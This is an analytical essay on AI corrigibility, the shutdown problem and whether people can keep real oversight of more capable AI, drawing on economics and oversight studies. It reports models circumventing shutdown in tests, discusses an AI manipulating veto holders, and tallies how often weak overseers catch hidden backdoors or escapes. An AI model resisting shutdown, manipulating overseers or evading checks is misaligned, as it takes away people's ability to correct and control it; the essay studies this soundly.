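Defenders of uncertainty-based deference can reply that a well-designed AI shouldn't be 99% sure, at least about what people want. An AI might far surpass people in law and engineering and still know less than they do about their own wishes, which also change. As long as it is rightly unsure about those wishes, it has a reason to ask. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that an AI should remain uncertain about a person's preferences and preserve that person's ability to correct or stop it.

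But the doubt has to be justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They conclude that an AI will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and will be ineffective if it is underconfident.

The philosopher David Thorstad offers a further defence in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), where he points out that a request to shut down is itself evidence that something is wrong. His dog would rather eat something revolting than leave it, but when told to drop it, would rather obey. Similarly, an AI that ordinarily prefers to keep running may prefer to stop when someone urgently asks it to. The calculation with higher stakes supports him if the AI cares about people and takes the warning seriously. If the AI is confident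 enough that the warning is mistaken, the same calculation favours carrying on.

People's knowledge of their own wishes is probably their most durable advantage over AI. But it helps them choose goals more than it helps them judge how to reach them. Someone may know that she wants a cooler climate without being able to judge a plan for cooling it. The advantage also shrinks as the AI learns what people want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when that order was already the best one.

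Milli and colleagues still want robots to err on the side of obedience for now, because the robots' models of people will be wrong. They found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out some of the things a person cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant things.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage an AI can do when its model of a person's values is wrong. In one example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability. One AI in ten has a sign error in its model of her values, so it counts the −50 outcome as 54. Nothing she says can make the action look bad to that AI, so it has no reason to obey her when she tells it to shut down. A faulty AI and a harmful action coincide 5% of the time, which lowers her expected value by 2.5, more than she could gain from all the other cases.

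If programmers instead hard-code the AI to obey the shutdown command, she can expect to gain 0.9. Carey therefore argues for making shutdown depend on one small, verified component, so that it works even if the AI has misunderstood human values. Neth makes the related complaint that once people can give misleading answers, designers have to get the AI's initial beliefs about human values right. That is presumably just as hard as specifying those values correctly, and the off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to do that.

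The game also assumes that the AI is already trying to do what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such an AI a difficult open problem in its own right. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an AI that treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in human correction, so a human veto only puts its plans at risk.

Clark argues that this holds even if the AI's goal is human welfare. The AI would then have no reason to destroy humanity, but it could still gain by manipulating the few people who hold the veto. Suppose 1,000 people out of eight billion hold it. If total welfare is the sum of everyone's welfare and each person has an equal amount, destroying all of the overseers' welfare would lower the total by only one part in eight million. Clark accepts that the incentive reverses for an AI that is truly unsure of its goal, under the conditions of the off-switch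 game, so whether usefulness protects the veto depends on which kind of AI people build.

### Deference that doesn't have to pay

Another approach is to build an AI that accepts correction whether or not it finds this useful. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. In the simple version with *p* at 0.99, a corrigible AI would wait for the person's decision, although waiting loses an average of 0.04 per decision. If she said no, it would stop, even though it would think there was an 84% chance that she was wrong.

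Soares and colleagues wanted such an AI to tolerate or help with shutdown, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changed. These goals are hard to achieve by adjusting an AI's rewards. For example, Carey shows that a large reward for shutting down can lead a properly working AI to switch itself off.

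A subtler method gives the AI the same expected reward for shutting down as for continuing, so it has no incentive to resist shutdown. But the AI may still stop the button from working if doing so brings even a slight gain, such as parts it can use for something else. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had met all their requirements and that the problem remained "wide-open".

*The shutdown problem* (2024), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, helps explain why. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. One of his theorems concerns agents that meet six conditions, such as having consistent preferences and not caring about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will try to keep the button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen with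 the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what would happen then.

One option is to build an agent with no preference between a longer and a shorter life. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents to prefer one history over another only if both were the same length. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could prolong the game by pressing a button. They learned to collect coins efficiently while choosing almost at random how long the game would last.

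Thorstad objects that this indifference makes agents much less useful. If a short game offered 1 coin and a longer one offered 100, a perfectly indifferent agent would still choose the short game half the time. Thorstad thinks worst-case assumptions about shutdown can lead developers to give up too much usefulness for safety. How much they give up depends on how often an AI has to choose between stopping early and doing something valuable.

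Newer proposals rank an AI's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a small set of goals that guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains, these goals have a strict order of priority, and the proof doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about human preferences. An AI with these goals could defer to someone who knew less than it. But the proof applies only to an AI that has those goals, so developers would still need a reliable way to instil them.

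The difference between a strict priority and an ordinary reward matters most as an AI's other opportunities improve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a toy model in which a learner, the "child", earns one reward from its own activity and another for attending to its supervisor, the "mother". The child can also switch the mother off to end her interruptions, and in the training environment it does so once the reward for care falls below about 82% of the reward from its own activity. If both rewards start at 10 and the reward from the child's own activity doubles, the reward for care would have to rise to more than 16 to keep the child from switching the mother off.

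Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, but clearer instructions reduced or eliminated the resistance. Thorstad discusses a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

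More capable models have since replaced the ones tested, and the task involved no serious harm, so the results are little evidence of how a superior AI would behave when the stakes were high. They show that a clear instruction can change an AI's behaviour without making human judgment any more useful to it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a more realistic way to test newer models, by replaying recorded tasks and inserting a request to stop at different points.

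*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept constraints it could overcome. It might accept them because it valued doing so, but building an AI with that value is the original alignment problem. Designers might instead make the constraints impossible to escape, but nobody has shown how to do that for a superintelligence. The paper leaves open the possibility that a capable AI would reason its way to corrigibility, perhaps because it saw the value of keeping people's trust.

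Obedience would also have to extend beyond the AI that receives the order. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an AI's decision to obey from whether the system and any subagents have shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* mentions another requirement from the same line of work, that the AI keep people informed enough to request a shutdown when they would benefit from one. People would still lack control of an AI that obeyed every order to stop if they didn't know when to give one.

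## Can people keep real control over what they cannot judge?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who rarely understands the proposals she receives keeps her formal authority but loses most of her real authority. This is the strongest objection to separating authority from usefulness altogether. Even if being good at a job doesn't give a person the right to decide, a right to overrule is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to use it. Much then depends on how good the principal's judgment has to be, and in particular on whether it has to match the AI's.

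### What a poor check is worth

Economic theory suggests that people don't have to lose control over what they cannot judge. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) studies a principal who can't see how hard an agent works. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine will run, on average, before it breaks down. The owner sees only when it breaks, which depends partly on luck. If she pays a flat fee, the repairman has no reason to try. If she ties his pay to the machine's running time, he tries harder, but he also wants compensation for bearing the risk of bad luck.

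In Holmstrom's worked case, the repairman would supply one unit of effort if the owner could watch him. When she can watch only the machine, he supplies half a unit under the best contract, and their combined welfare falls by a quarter. Holmstrom proved that any further information about what an agent such as the repairman did, "however imperfect", can make both parties better off. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

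Suppose an inspector who couldn't repair a machine herself flags 30% of careless jobs and 10% of careful ones. She misses most careless work, but if the owner deducts $100 from the repairman's pay for each flag, a careless job costs him $20 more on average than a careful one. The owner can then make the rest of the repairman's pay depend less on luck. An inspector who flagged 20% of both kinds of job would add nothing, however little she charged.

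The information can also come from somebody who doesn't understand the work. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of oil executives, whose firms all make money when the oil price rises. A shareholder who knows nothing about drilling can allow for this by comparing a firm with its rivals, although many firms don't base bonuses on that comparison.

The principle holds only if the agent dislikes risk and the principal can change what the agent gets when the signal changes. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that an informative signal may have no value if pay can't respond to it, for instance because the agent already gets the legal minimum. For an AI, the closest equivalent to a pay cut is probably retraining, tighter limits on what it can access, or shutdown. A weak check on an AI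 is therefore useful to someone who can already do one of these things, because it makes their existing authority more effective, but it can't give them that authority.

### Checking an answer and finding one

A person can sometimes check an answer that she could not have found. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 × 97 works.

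How far this helps depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts mathematical proofs and formally verified code with open-ended research. A principal can delegate a proof without trusting whoever writes it, because a machine can check each step. For open-ended research, she needs either an agent she trusts or expensive, laborious oversight. Even with a proof, someone has to confirm that it proves the statement they cared about. Some answers are also harder to check than to produce. An AI might propose a new drug in a minute, but doctors might need years of trials to learn whether it is safe.

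Neither of these reasons for optimism is an argument from comparative advantage. The informativeness principle concerns whether a check reveals anything new. The checker's potential earnings elsewhere affect whether the check is worth paying for, but not whether it works. The gap between checking and finding is a difference between two tasks for one person, while comparative advantage involves comparing two parties. If checking proofs is easier than finding them for people, it is probably easier for AI as well, so the gap doesn't show that people have the lower opportunity cost of checking.

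### When people have the last word

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the AI provided input and a person made the final decision.

The results are in Hedges' *g*, which measures a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. Where the AI was better, letting people decide made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own.

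One set of experiments in the review, by Cabrera and colleagues, used the same design for different tasks:

| | AI alone | People alone | People deciding with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, letting people overrule an AI case by case does the least good where the AI is furthest ahead of them.

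Most of the AI in that review predates current systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review's 2022–23 studies, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two on its own, by 0.35. The review was itself done under light human oversight, with AI agents doing the searching, screening and data extraction and the researchers checking samples of 30 papers at each step.

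The main objection to this pessimistic reading is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people got both, the combination did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range includes zero. No study varied feedback on purpose, so something else about those studies might explain the difference.

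If Berger and colleagues are right, overseers can learn when to trust an AI, but only where somebody eventually finds out the right answer, as happens with birds and hotel reviews. When only the AI understands a plan, people may never find out whether it was right, or may find out too late.

These averages are also an imperfect test of a veto, because the AI in these experiments was generally trying to give the right answer and the score counted every error equally. A veto that slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if it prevents an occasional disaster. But that requires people to resist the AI when it is wrong, and they often don't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when what they took to be an AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced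 the effect but didn't remove it. The paper also describes recruiters who read résumés less carefully, and chose worse, when they had a better AI.

### Radiologists and AI in Sweden

Breast screening offers a more encouraging example. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to screening by radiologists working with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. Gommers and colleagues published the full results, for about 106,000 women, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the standard method, and raised no more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

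The trial does not prove that a human veto over AI works, because both groups had radiologists. It measured what happens when a screening programme adds AI to human readers. To measure the value of a veto, researchers would have to compare the same AI with and without a person who can overrule it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also explains that the AI in the trial sorted scans by risk, sending the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, and gave the radiologists advice. The gain could have come from the sorting, the advice, or the radiologists' use of either.

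Studies of AI reading mammograms on its own don't settle the question either. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, AI alone detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. The AI would also have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the reader. A person with a veto might have prevented some of the unnecessary recalls, or might have overruled the AI on some of the extra cancers it detected.

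Screening is also an unusually favourable setting for overseers, because radiologists trained for years without AI, and biopsies and later diagnoses eventually show whether the radiologist or the AI was right.

### As the gap widens

Nobody can yet test people against an AI that far surpasses them at everything. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used weaker AI models as stand-ins for the overseers and had them play against stronger ones. They measured the gap in points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games in 11. In the study, a 400-point gap is a difference in general ability, which may matter more or less in a particular game.

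They also allowed for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every stage has to work, so three stages that each succeed 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. With the best number of stages for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated these chances of success across a gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
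|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two stronger models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a stronger model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate makes it look much more reliable than it is, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. An overseer also usually has to succeed more than once. Even with a 90% chance each time, the chance of seven successes in a row is only 48%.

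These numbers come from simple games with AI overseers, so they don't predict how well human overseers would do. But they show that results depend on the rules of the game as well as the gap in ability. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight so that extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the party being overseen. *The Oversight Game* summarises an earlier study of weak models judging strong ones, which also found that the approach worked in some settings and failed when the gap became too large.

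### People supervising AI agents

Experiments with human overseers involve smaller gaps, but the overseers still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned all the participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

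Participants fixed this silent fault in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. After seeing how their work had actually performed, they fixed it in 18 of 35 in the second. Their confidence was a poor guide to their success. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Those who caught it spent nearly twice as long on the task, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

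A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed the silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest a problem for anyone overseeing a reliable AI, because a reliable AI produces long runs of good work.

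Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people and a web-browsing agent. In the first, one task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable.

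All of these were short tasks in a laboratory or office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work, although firms already depend on this oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. It also cites a comparison of two AI systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. A developer can therefore make an AI easier to oversee without making it noticeably more accurate.

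### Losing the skill to intervene

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further difficulty, which she called the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over a job, the operator is left to watch it and step in when it fails. But operators keep their skills by doing the job, which the machine now does. As the machine improves, they get less practice, and the cases left to them get harder.

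Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, and ask for permission so often that users start approving requests without looking. They describe the result as "oversight degrades the overseer".

They also describe how the damage could compound. Developers often train AI on signs of human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will reward fluent, skimmable plans, which make the next overseer less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training treats approval as evidence that the work was good.

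Their position paper gathers evidence of varying strength on lost skills. The evidence includes studies of reduced vigilance and critical thinking among people who use automated systems for long periods, early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, and software developers' own accounts. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that her coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Her report doesn't show how many more faults she would miss, and weaker brain connectivity during one kind of task doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

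In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners at Python fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If these results hold more widely, a firm that lets its programmers' skills lapse can't expect their growing experience of supervising AI to make up for it.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though the information they needed was in front of them. It gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing contracts drafted by AI, may no longer notice a strategic omission that she would have caught when she wrote them herself. It recommends that professionals who work with AI practise regularly without it, as pilots do.

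Mitchell and colleagues also recommend such practice, along with shifts, breaks and rotation between tasks. They suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer finds them. An employer could then at least measure how good the oversight was, which it cannot do from the overseer's confidence or approval rate. But all these measures take time away from other work, and a firm that chose overseers only to minimise today's costs would have little reason to pay for them.

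### What European law counts as oversight

European law distinguishes a person who oversees a decision from one who merely signs it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. A bank might try to avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every loan refusal its software produces. As the World Economic Forum piece explains, regulators don't accept such a token review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

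Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. These duties don't yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the *National Law Review* reported that month.

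The GDPR test requires an overseer both to understand the case and to be able to change the outcome, because without the first she is a rubber stamp and without the second she is only an adviser. Neither law requires her to make better decisions than the system does, and neither considers what she could have produced in another job. But legislators can guarantee only that someone may intervene. Whether she can still tell when to do so depends on her training and practice, and the rules are largely written as if she has both.

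### How much competence a veto needs

The power to stop an AI is useful in individual cases if the person who holds it stops harmful actions sufficiently more often than good ones. Let *b* be the share of an AI's proposals that are harmful, *L* the loss from a harmful one and *G* the gain from a good one. If the overseer stops a share *h* of the harmful proposals and a share *f* of the good ones, her veto adds

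*b × h × L − (1 − b) × f × G*

to the average value of a proposal. The veto is worth having when *h / f* is greater than *(1 − b)G / bL*.

Suppose one proposal in 100 is harmful, and carrying out a good one gains 1 unit. If carrying out a harmful one loses 10 units, the overseer has to be about ten times as likely to stop a harmful proposal as a good one for her oversight to do more good than harm. If it loses 50, she has to be only about twice as likely. In the table, she has a 28% chance of catching a harmful proposal, which is the rate at which participants fixed silent faults in their first round with the coding agent.

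| Harmful proposals stopped | Good proposals stopped | Loss from a harmful proposal | Value the veto adds per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 1% | 10 | +0.018 |
| 28% | 5% | 10 | −0.022 |
| 28% | 5% | 50 | +0.091 |
| 5% | 5% | 50 | −0.025 |

An overseer who misses nearly three-quarters of the harm can therefore still be worth having if she rarely stops good work or if the harm is serious. She can be much less capable than the AI in every other respect. But these figures assume that the AI doesn't tailor its harmful proposals to get past her. If it learns which faults she overlooks, *h* will fall.

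The formula does not include the overseer's opportunity cost. The overseer in the last row might have no other work, so she could make each check without giving up any other output. If an employer counted checks rather than the faults they caught, she would have the comparative advantage in checking, but her veto would still do harm. The overseer in the first row might be an engineer whose time is very expensive. She would know how to use her veto, but an employer would have to decide whether it was worth her salary.

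People can also exercise judgment before the AI acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would lose the benefit of having an agent if she approved each reply, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she might notice too late that it had been giving away confidential results. The paper proposes that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, and then inspect its records and revise the rules.

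This requires the researcher to know what she has promised to keep confidential, which she probably knows better than the AI does, but she doesn't have to judge every reply. She still needs some way to tell whether the agent followed her rules. Baum and colleagues list failures of compliance and inspection among the ways their scheme could go wrong, and an agent far more capable than its overseer could make both hard to detect. She could ask another AI to inspect the records, but she would then have to judge how independent that AI was.

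A person who can't judge any of this can still refuse everything, like the ignorant principal in Aghion and Tirole's model. In the example where a harmful proposal causes a loss of 10, she would give up an average of 0.89 per proposal, since nearly all of them are good. The better she can tell harmful proposals from good ones, the less of the AI's good work she has to give up.

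## Does being useful give people power over those they serve?

A right to refuse protects people only as long as somebody has to respect it. An AI system, or a company or government that runs one, might respect it because it needs what people provide. A printer who sells his work to a publisher doesn't thereby get a say in which books she publishes, but he might get one by refusing to print unless she gives it to him. If comparative advantage keeps people useful, perhaps they can always bargain for a say in what AI does.

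### Taxpayers who can hide their money

The classic case is the rise of parliaments in Western Europe, where rulers who needed money gave influence to the people who had it. Bates and Lien (1985) modelled this bargain in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*. In their model, a ruler wants revenue, but his subjects can move or hide some of what they own. He may collect more by adopting policies they like, because they will then pay more willingly.

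Imagine a king who taxes two subjects at 10%, each with wealth of 1,000. A merchant keeps his wealth in silver and ships, and could put 60% of it out of the king's reach. A landowner could hide only 10%. Each pays 100 if he cooperates. If they resent the king's policies and shield as much as they can, the merchant pays 40 and the landowner 90. The king therefore gains 60 by winning over the merchant and only 10 by winning over the landowner, so if the two disagree about going to war, he has more reason to listen to the merchant.

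The two subjects are equally rich and could contribute equally to the treasury. The merchant has more influence only because he can more easily withhold his money. Bates and Lien likewise conclude that citizens get a better bargain as their assets become more mobile. They think this helps explain the origins and limitations of democracy, since influence goes to the particular groups that can avoid taxation.

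### Governments that live on oil

If rulers share power because they need taxes, a ruler with another source of income should share less power. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2001) tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he controlled for income and other differences. Ross offered three explanations, of which only the first is about bargaining over taxes. Governments with oil income can keep taxes low and spend generously, so citizens demand less accountability. They can also afford more repression. And oil wealth may not bring the education and new occupations that usually accompany growth.

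Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states may differ from other countries in ways that predate their oil industries, so Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800. They found that reliance on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship in the long run, and if anything did the opposite. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed their data in 2014 and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only from the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept far more of the income.

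That timing fits the tax explanation, though it fits the one about repression equally well. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may be able to outlast a government's need for revenue. (Norway also still taxes its citizens heavily, so it is not a clean test.)

### If AI replaces the taxpayers

A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might come to resemble an oil state. Several writers expect AI to weaken people's bargaining position in this way and others.

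In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguishes AI that replaces people from AI that lets them do new things. People who remain indispensable to creating wealth can insist on a share of it. If machines replace them, they lose bargaining power at work and in politics, and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people who have lost their power cannot change the arrangement that left them without it.

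*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to society as a whole. States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and businesses have needed them as workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need, along with formal rights such as the vote, has done much to keep institutions responsive to human interests. AI could gradually remove the need without any rebellion, by replacing people wherever it was cheaper or better. People's influence could then shrink further, because companies could spend money earned from AI on lobbying for rules that favoured it, and a government that needed fewer workers would have less reason to resist.

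The economist Roger Myerson (2026) writes in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that motors replaced muscle, while electric communications made human brains more useful. During the twentieth century, far more people came to work with information in the large organisations that decide how resources are used, and Myerson thinks this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse this trend. He divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home during the covid-19 pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. In principle, generative AI could replace any networker. Organisations would then grow larger while fewer people directed them, and Myerson fears that this concentration of power could undermine political institutions unless people reinforce the local foundations of those institutions.

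Myerson's forecast is a particular problem for the argument from trade because people remain useful in it. Displaced networkers move into caretaking, much as comparative advantage suggests they should. A hospital group needs both nurses and budget managers, but the managers have more influence over which hospitals close. People could all find the work in which AI's lead is smallest and still lose influence as a group.

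A defender of the argument can reply that caretakers could strike, since people would always have something to sell and could refuse to sell it.

### What a walkout would cost

A hypothetical AI economy would produce 1,000 on its own, and a human population would produce 10. Trade between them raises the total to 1,012, and they split the gain of 2 equally.

| | AI economy | People |
|---|---|---|
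| Income without trade | 1,000 | 10 |
| Income with trade | 1,001 | 11 |
| Loss if trade ends | 0.1% | 9% |

Trade leaves both sides better off, as comparative advantage predicts. But if people stopped trading, they would lose a large part of their income, while the AI side would lose very little of its own. Even an equal split of the gains may overstate how well people would do, because it assumes that one more unit matters as much to them as to the AI. In standard bargaining theory, the needier side usually settles for less.

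Better terms of trade for people would weaken their threat to stop trading. If people received the whole gain, they would have 12, and the AI would lose nothing when trade ended. If the AI took nearly all of it, people would lose almost nothing by walking away, but the AI would still lose only 0.2%. The AI can never lose more than 2 when people withdraw, because that is all their trade adds. People would also have to withdraw together. If one person in ten refused to work and the AI could buy the same services from the other nine, it might lose nothing.

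People would have much more leverage over an AI that needed them. If the AI economy in the example could produce only 500 on its own, perhaps because it relied on people to make its chips, trade would add 502, and an equal split would give the AI 751 and people 261. In a walkout, the AI would lose a third of its income and people would lose 96% of theirs. People wouldn't walk out lightly, but the AI would have good reason to avoid provoking them. AI today is closer to this second case, since people still build its data centres and keep its power stations running.

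The theorem guarantees some gain in both cases, but people's leverage depends on how large the gain is and who could do without it.

Albert Hirschman made a similar point about countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He described an "influence effect", by which a dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself (summarised in Eichengreen 2026). His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Germany often paid above world prices, which made its partners more reluctant to lose the business. Germany gained influence from the trade even though Bulgaria was the one supplying useful exports.

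Influence in trade depends on more than size. The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang have built a measure of how much power a country could gain by threatening to disrupt trade. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than its economy would suggest. A small supplier of something essential can therefore have more influence than its income implies, and people might too if they supplied something AI couldn't replace.

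### Buying a say

In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner identified a gap in Hirschman's reasoning. If the less dependent side has already used its strength to get the best terms of trade it can, it can't use that strength again to extract a political favour. To get one, it has to offer better economic terms in return. The more dependent side can make such an offer too, so unequal dependence doesn't by itself determine who influences whom.

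This gives people a better chance than Hirschman's account does. In the first example, they could offer the AI their entire gain of 1 in exchange for a say in its decisions. The AI should accept if having to listen costs it less than 1. But 1 is about 0.1% of its income, so people could afford only concessions that hardly mattered to it. They might buy the right to be consulted about noise from a data centre, but not the right to stop a project worth 50 to the AI, at least if they were likely to use that right. Paying the full 1 would also return their income to 10, the same as without trade.

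Hirschman revisited his book in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978) and found another reason for hope for the weaker side. A large country pays little attention to a partner that makes up a tiny part of its trade, while the small country thinks about the relationship constantly and works harder to escape it. This is less reassuring if the stronger party is an AI that can run many copies of itself, because it could assign some of them to watch each of its small partners.

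### When others need labour enough to seize it

A threat to withdraw work is effective only if people are free to withdraw it. Ricardo's theorem assumes they are, but a stronger party that badly needs their work may force them to do it. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom are more likely where labour is scarce, because free workers there would command high wages. For example, after disease and conquest had wiped out much of the Caribbean's population, Europeans brought in slaves.

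Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model of how this works. An employer offers a worker a contract and also decides how much to spend on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusal more costly, including guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. If the worker's alternative is worth *ū* to her and the employer can inflict a punishment of *g* before she gets away, refusing leaves her with

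*ū − g*

A worker who could earn 50 elsewhere would normally reject any job worth less than that to her. If the employer can threaten to make her 30 worse off for refusing, she will accept a job worth 20. Her work is just as useful as before, but the employer pays less for it.

Coercion benefits an employer most when he wants a lot of effort. Without force, he has to pay workers for good results, which they produce more often when they try harder. Threats let him avoid those payments, so they save him more when he wants more effort. Employers in the model therefore use more force when demand for labour rises, and more productive employers use more force. Workers with better alternatives suffer less coercion.

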